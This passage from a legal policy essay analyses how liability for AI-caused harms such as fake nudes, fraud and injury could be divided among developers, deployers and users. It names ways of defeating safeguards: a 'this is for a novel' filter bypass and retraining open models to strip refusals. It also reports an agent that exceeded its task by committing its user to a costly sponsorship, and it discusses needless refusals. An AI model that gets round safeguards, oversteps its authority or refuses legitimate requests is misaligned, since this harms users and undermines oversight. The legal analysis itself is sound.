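The duty can cover monitoring as well as refusals. In *Bouck*, Meta said that it relied heavily on automated review and didn't know what the advertisements contained. Seeborg found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to give the review to software. He thought a jury could infer that Meta knew about advertisements as obviously fraudulent as these. Goldman criticises him for not looking more closely at when a machine's scan amounts to knowledge. The criticism is fair for a system that screens billions of messages, most of them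 harmless. Counting every scanned message as known would also give companies a reason to scan less, a problem that also arises with threats of violence.

In March 2026, the White House proposed that states should not be allowed to hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. Tran thinks such a rule would probably leave narrow design requirements in place, such as the requirement in California's SB 243 that companion chatbots have procedures for users in a crisis. A broader duty to keep monitoring users would be easier to challenge, because a developer could argue that the state was in effect holding it liable for what users did. The proposal might therefore leave states freer to require built-in protections than monitoring, even for harms, such as planned violence, that monitoring catches better.

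Even a reasonable-design rule puts more pressure on providers to avoid dangerous answers than to avoid needless refusals. Someone injured by a dangerous answer can sue, but a nurse who is refused an answer about drug doses has little reason to hire a lawyer, so juries will rarely hear about the harm refusals cause. Courts could partly correct this by admitting evidence of how many legitimate requests a proposed safeguard would have blocked. A plaintiff who argues that the model should have refused would then have to show that a stricter version would still have been useful to the people who needed it.

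## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

If people can sue AI companies over what their models produce, courts will still have to decide who pays, because several parties usually contribute to the harm. When a man uses an app to turn a photograph of his neighbour into a fake nude, he chose to make the image, but the deployer ran the app and the developer trained a model that could produce it. Lawyers have at least four principles for dividing responsibility among them, and these often conflict.

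### Principles that conflict

Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, whether or not they are to blame. Suppose a deployer could stop 100 fake nudes a year with a $50,000 filter, while the developer would have to spend $200,000 on retraining to achieve the same result. Of the two companies, the deployer should be liable under Calabresi's rule. But the users who make the images could avoid the harm at no cost by not making them.

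Another principle is that whoever controls a safeguard should be liable, since nobody else can improve it. That party can often act at the lowest cost. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer add a filter or close an account, so if liability depended only on current control, developers could escape it by publishing the weights.

It is also hard to tell who is in control when an AI agent carries out a task in many steps. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would also ask what the user had authorised and whose judgement he relied on, and would use the record of the interaction to find where the agent departed from its task. The task included contacting people but not committing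 the man to a large payment. A court can't trace this if the company has deleted its logs.

Liability can also depend on what a company knew. A company that ignored repeated warnings about a weakness is easier to blame than one that had no warning. But a rule based only on knowledge gives companies a reason not to look for problems, as the lawsuits over threats of violence show.

The last principle is to pursue the wrongdoer first. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) sets out when the law should also pursue a gatekeeper, someone who can prevent the wrong by withholding their help. Penalties must be failing to deter wrongdoers, the gatekeeper must be able to detect the misconduct reliably and at a reasonable cost, and wrongdoers must be unable to switch easily to a less careful gatekeeper.

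In the case of nudification, an image app meets most of these conditions, although a determined user can still run an open model at home. A bank may be a better gatekeeper against fraud than a chatbot that writes scam emails, even though the bank has less to do with the wrongdoing.

### What each proposal would encourage

The main proposals combine these principles differently, and each would lead companies to spend money on different safeguards.

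| Proposal | What it encourages | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Safeguards that cost less than the harm they prevent | Looking for risks nobody has noticed yet |
| Strict liability for severe harms | Refusal, verified access, delayed release | Useful answers on dangerous subjects |
| Immunity for other people's unlawful use | Whatever customers and publicity demand | Harm to people who aren't customers |
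| Safe harbour for audited safeguards | Safeguards that the auditor tests | Safeguards that the auditor doesn't test |
| Duties along the supply chain | Testing, records, monitoring, sharing information | Compensation |

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence, under which a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. One example is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet. It would be strange to make the developer pay for the theft merely because it released a model that teaches well. But a developer can be negligent if it lets thieves copy its weights or gives a dangerous model to a customer it had reason to distrust.

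The main difficulty is proving carelessness, since most of the evidence is in the company's files. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. This inference helps much less in cases of misuse, where the model may have done exactly what the user requested.

Negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial or emotional harm, which leaves out many victims of fraud and fake nudes. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to cover models that behave as a human wrongdoer would, such as a sales agent that defrauds a customer. An image editor that undresses a stranger might qualify, but a chatbot that writes a polite email for a scammer probably wouldn't.

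Strict liability would make the company pay however careful it had been. Its supporters include the legal scholars Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson. Ramakrishnan objects that a company would bear all the costs of its model's answers but receive only part of their benefits. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine, it would make its model say too little about medicines.

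The economist Steven Shavell's general reply to this kind of objection is that the government should subsidise activities that benefit other people. But a subsidy for AI development as a whole wouldn't change the decision about the medicine, because the developer would receive it even if it refused the question. To change that decision, the government would have to pay for particular kinds of answers, which would be very hard to administer.

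A narrower form of strict liability would apply only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Courts have usually refused to impose this kind of liability on people who only sell dangerous things, but legislators could. The proposal looks most reasonable for biology, because a single failure could be catastrophic and companies already offer verified access to professionals. It is harder to apply to cybersecurity, because people use the same ability to find flaws whether they are repairing a program or attacking it. No developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so strict liability would deter less than the size of the harm suggests unless the law also required insurance.

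The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It recommends that Congress stop states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". States could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers. The law firm Alston & Bird says the scope of the third-party clause is unclear.

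Supporters of the immunity can point out that courts don't usually make a car dealer check whether a buyer has a driving licence. This comparison fits a developer that publishes weights better than one that runs the model itself. A dealer doesn't see how the car is driven after the sale, whereas a company that hosts its model receives every request and can block the answer. The immunity would also remove the gatekeeper in the cases where Kraakman thought one was needed. For example, if an anonymous user abroad makes a fake nude, the victim could have nobody to sue.

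Another problem Tran describes is that a user's prompt and the model's design produce the answer together. A developer could blame almost any failure on the user's conduct, and a victim could call it a design defect. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by withholding the immunity when the developer left out a reasonable safeguard, but the rule would then be close to a negligence standard.

A safe harbour would protect companies from liability if their safeguards had passed an independent audit, much as the DMCA protects hosts that meet its conditions. Companies would know in advance what the law required, and victims could still sue companies that hadn't passed. But a company might prepare for the audit and then do nothing while attackers find ways around its filters. Legislators could reduce this risk by making the protection expire after a few months, allowing unannounced tests, and withdrawing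 protection from a company that learns of a serious weakness and doesn't fix it. These conditions would help only if auditors could fail a client without serious financial loss.

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to companies along the supply chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers of high-risk systems must assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They must also monitor their systems after sale. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. These duties address a gap that the Center for American Progress, a think tank, found in early 2024, when developers put safeguards in their own apps but required almost none from other companies that rented their models.

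A fine under the AI Act doesn't compensate victims, and each company in the chain may blame the next. A breach of a regulatory duty can still help a victim prove a separate claim for compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also lets an injured person recover the whole loss from any one of several liable companies, but it covers too few kinds of injury to help most victims of fake nudes or fraud.

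### The bills in Congress and the state laws

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). None of the liability proposals below seems to have become law by early December 2026.

| Federal proposal | What it would do | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Bar states from penalising developers for others' unlawful use | Recommendations to Congress, March 2026 |
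| AI LEAD Act | Let injured people sue developers on product liability principles | Senate bill from 2025 |
| House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks; block state laws on model development for three years | Draft, June 2026 |
| Senate talks led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Impose a duty of care against catastrophic risks; let the government block unsafe models; override state AI laws | No published text by mid-September 2026 |
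| House Democrat's draft | Make it easier for injured people to sue developers | Draft |

WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the White House framework isn't binding. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's criticism that the House draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* summarises the draft's main duties, and its *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the Democrats' proposal.

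The Senate plan is the most ambitious, but Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would cover only catastrophic risks from the most capable models. It would therefore not directly address fake nudes, fraud or defamation. If it also overrode state laws on those subjects, victims could have less protection than they do now.

Some states have legislated on parts of the problem. California's AB 316 stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself solely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. A Colorado law adopted in 2026 divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed, but only in certain discrimination cases.

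### When a provider could face criminal charges

Criminal liability usually requires more than carelessness. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) asked who would be guilty under German law if a user made realistic CSAM with a generative model. Computer scientists wrote a basic scenario and varied 11 of its features, such as whether the user downloaded the model. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the versions separately, then resolved their disagreements.

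They concluded that under German law the user would normally be the main offender. The person legally responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding the crime, but only if they acted intentionally, which can include knowingly accepting the risk. A company can't commit a crime in Germany, so prosecutors would have to charge an individual, such as its legal representative.

A provider with state-of-the-art moderation is unlikely to be guilty of aiding the user if the moderation reduces the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates. Weak or missing moderation could suggest that the provider accepted the risk. A ban on CSAM in the terms of use does not by itself protect the provider from liability, and could even help a prosecutor prove that the provider foresaw the risk.

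A provider's safeguards for a hosted model must be up to date each time a user sends a request, while those for a model it can't control after release must be up to date when the user downloads it. If someone else then modifies the model, criminal liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last.

The provider's own conduct can make the offence more serious. It isn't guilty of storing a user's illegal images until it learns of them, and it must then act promptly. It could be guilty of aiding their distribution if it knowingly lets users share them, and it could become a main offender if it knowingly sells data containing them.

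Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend hosted models because a provider that can see misuse can also stop it. They do so even though knowing about misuse increases a provider's legal risk, which might seem to favour companies that don't monitor use. Their conclusions are expert interpretations of hypothetical cases, and a German court could disagree. The conclusions also apply to a crime that requires intent, so they don't show when a careless company should pay damages.

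### Three cases that divide the proposals

Suppose AI is used to make a fake nude of a real person in three separate cases. In the first, a small firm rented a model for its photo app and switched off the developer's nudity filter because customers complained about false alarms. In the second, a user of another app spent two days getting round a filter that stops nearly everyone else. In the third, someone downloaded an open-weight model, retrained it to stop refusing, and published the altered version.

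The table gives the likely result under each proposal, assuming that it covers this kind of harm.

| Rule | Deployer switches off the filter | User defeats a reasonable filter | Stranger alters an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Deployer pays, and perhaps the developer | User pays | Stranger pays, and the developer if the release was careless |
| Strict liability | Both companies pay | User and companies pay | Stranger and developer pay |
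| Immunity for developers | Deployer pays | User pays | Stranger pays |
| Audited safe harbour | Deployer loses its protection | Companies keep their protection | Depends on whether the audit covered retraining |
| Supply-chain duties | Regulator can fine the deployer | No fine if the companies met their duties | Regulator can fine whoever breached a duty |

The deployer is the obvious party to pay in the first case, because it controlled the filter and chose to remove it. Ramakrishnan discusses a university that carelessly retrains a rented model to diagnose rare diseases, and sees no reason to blame the developer unless the developer had grounds to distrust the university. The developer is easier to blame in the case of the photo app, because it supplied the switch. If it could see that an app for the general public had turned the filter off, it should have asked why or cut off access.

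The developer and deployer can divide such losses by contract. The neighbour has no contract with either of them, so the law has to protect her even if the developer's terms make the deployer responsible for everything. Otherwise, a developer could pass its liability to a firm with no money to compensate her.

A user who defeats a reasonable filter should be the first to be held liable. Holding the company liable as well would encourage it to block more legitimate requests, with little chance of stopping such a persistent user. But merely having a filter doesn't make it reasonable. If a user can get past it by adding "this is for a novel", the filter is weak, and once that method is public, the company has to assume that others will try it.

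With the open model, the stranger may be anonymous and the developer no longer controls the copy, so a court should examine the decision to release the weights. Developers know that people retrain open models to remove refusals, so a careful developer would test what its model can do without them. If the model could then give detailed help with a biological weapon, releasing it would be very hard to defend.

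The answer is less clear for an ordinary image model. Ramakrishnan notes that open release helps independent safety researchers, protects privacy and may reduce the market power of a few companies. Removing explicit pictures from the training data would be a reasonable precaution, since it makes nudification harder even after someone removes the refusals. A developer that took such precautions should not have to pay for everything a stranger later did with the model. A website that hosts the altered model is then a better gatekeeper, because it can still take the file down.

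### Dividing a $1 million loss

Sometimes the injured person is also the user. Suppose a woman asks a home-repair app how to move a power socket. The deployer switched off the developer's safety warnings, so the app doesn't tell her to cut the electricity. She also ignores a notice telling her to hire an electrician. She gets a severe shock, and her medical costs and lost earnings come to $1 million.

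Suppose a jury finds an injured user 49% at fault for her $1 million loss, the deployer 36% and the developer 15%. The developer bears a share because it knew that deployers often switched off the warnings. Under *pure comparative fault*, the court subtracts the user's share from the loss, so she recovers $510,000. Some American states deny any compensation once the injured person's share reaches 50%, and others do so at 51%. A few still use *contributory negligence*, which denies compensation if the injured person was at fault to any degree.

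| Rule | User 49% at fault | User 50% at fault | User 51% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $510,000 | $500,000 | $490,000 |
| No recovery at 50% or more | $510,000 | $0 | $0 |
| No recovery at 51% or more | $510,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Raising the user's share of fault from 49% to 50% costs her $10,000 under the first rule and $510,000 under the second. The second rule therefore gives companies a strong reason to collect evidence that their users were at fault. An extra notice might help the deployer more in court than a safeguard that prevents the accident, even if nobody reads the notice.

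Now suppose she is 49% at fault and the deployer is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, she collects $150,000 from the developer. Some states would instead divide the deployer's share between her and the developer in proportion to their fault. The developer then owes 15/64 of the loss, or about $234,000, and she bears the rest. Under *joint and several liability*, she can collect both companies' shares, $510,000 in total, from the developer.

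The developer chose to do business with the deployer and could have required it to carry insurance, while the injured woman probably didn't know which company had trained the model. These are reasons to hold the developer jointly and severally liable, though that may seem harsh for a company that was only 15% at fault. Such liability would encourage developers to check the companies that rent their models, but it would also make it harder for small firms to rent one.

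### How mock jurors assigned fault

These rules depend on percentages that jurors have to estimate. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people choose these percentages. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

The mock jurors first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They divided it again after learning that an AI system can't legally be at fault. Before a third round, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed.

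Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. They then had to reassign that fault. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, they moved some of it to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it to the deployer.

One participant first assigned 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The participant then raised the victim's share to 25% and lowered the deployer's to 30%. If the deployer had taken over the AI's share instead, the victim's would have stayed at 10%. On a $1 million loss under pure comparative fault, the increase in the victim's share would reduce the victim's compensation from $900,000 to $750,000.

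In some of the 71 verdicts, everyone's share grew in proportion. Excluding those, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). Whether the larger figure is a problem depends on whether the deployer ought to answer for everything its AI does.

Thresholds had much less effect. Among participants who learned of a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed it in the third round, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only of rules without one. Nine of the ten crossings helped the victim. Across all four rules tested, knowing about the threshold raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side of it by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

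The rule that denies compensation at 50% had an estimated effect of 4.7 points, but the interval, from −3.0 to 12.5, is too wide to rule out either no effect or a substantial one. Of the 27 verdicts that had put the victim between 50% and 70% at fault, three moved below 50%. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the victim's share from 33% to 50%, which removed all compensation.

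Real juries may respond more strongly to a 51% bar than the mock jurors did. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue, who found that juries in states with the bar were less likely to assign victims more than 50% of the fault than juries in states without it. Other differences between the states could explain that result. The mock jurors also decided alone, whereas a real jury would argue about whether the victim deserved to receive no compensation.

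Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for deployers and users who handle generative AI carelessly. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some pollution cases. The proposal would help a victim when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim, as they did in 40 of the 97 verdicts. The study also didn't include a separate developer, so it can't show how jurors would divide fault between the company that trained a model and the one that rented it.

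### Drafting lessons from the takedown laws

FOSTA's broad wording led Craigslist to close a whole section of its site. The Take It Down Act is more precise about what a platform must remove, at whose request and by when. A law on AI should be similarly specific. "Do not make a realistic sexual image of an identifiable person without that person's consent" gives a company much clearer instructions than "prevent foreseeable harm".

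To address planned violence, a law could require trained reviewers, written criteria for referrals and a record of each serious decision, because no list of forbidden requests would be enough. The law should also assign each duty to the party that can perform it. Developers can test a model before release and tell deployers what each safeguard does. Deployers can run the filters, keep the records and handle complaints.

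The law should penalise providers both for giving harmful answers and for refusing legitimate requests. Suppose a provider earns 2 cents from an answer and owes $10,000 if the answer proves harmful. It will refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 500,000. If it also owes $10 for each legitimate request it refuses, it will refuse only when the chance is above about 1 in 1,000. That threshold is about right if $10,000 and $10 are the true costs of the two errors.

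A regulator could estimate the total owed from a random sample of refusals. In the United States, a fine for declining to answer might violate the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court has treated platforms' choices about what to publish as protected expression. Congress could instead make a low rate of needless refusals a condition of the safe harbour, though companies might challenge that too.

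Users should get a reason when a company blocks a request or closes an account, and an appeal should take a few clicks. People seldom use the DMCA's formal counter-notices, but they often use the simpler complaint systems that the DSA requires. The final appeal against a ban should go to an outside body. When a filter blocks a scientist's question, the scientist needs something faster, such as a link to apply for verified access with a deadline for the decision.

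Companies should also have to publish their error rates, using definitions written into the law. The networks' official reports under NetzDG could miss removals that the law had prompted. An AI company could similarly report few refusals by leaving out requests that a classifier blocked or that the company sent to a weaker model. The law should require companies to count all of these and report what share were mistakes for each kind of harm. Companies should also have to estimate how much misuse got through and how long they took to stop it.
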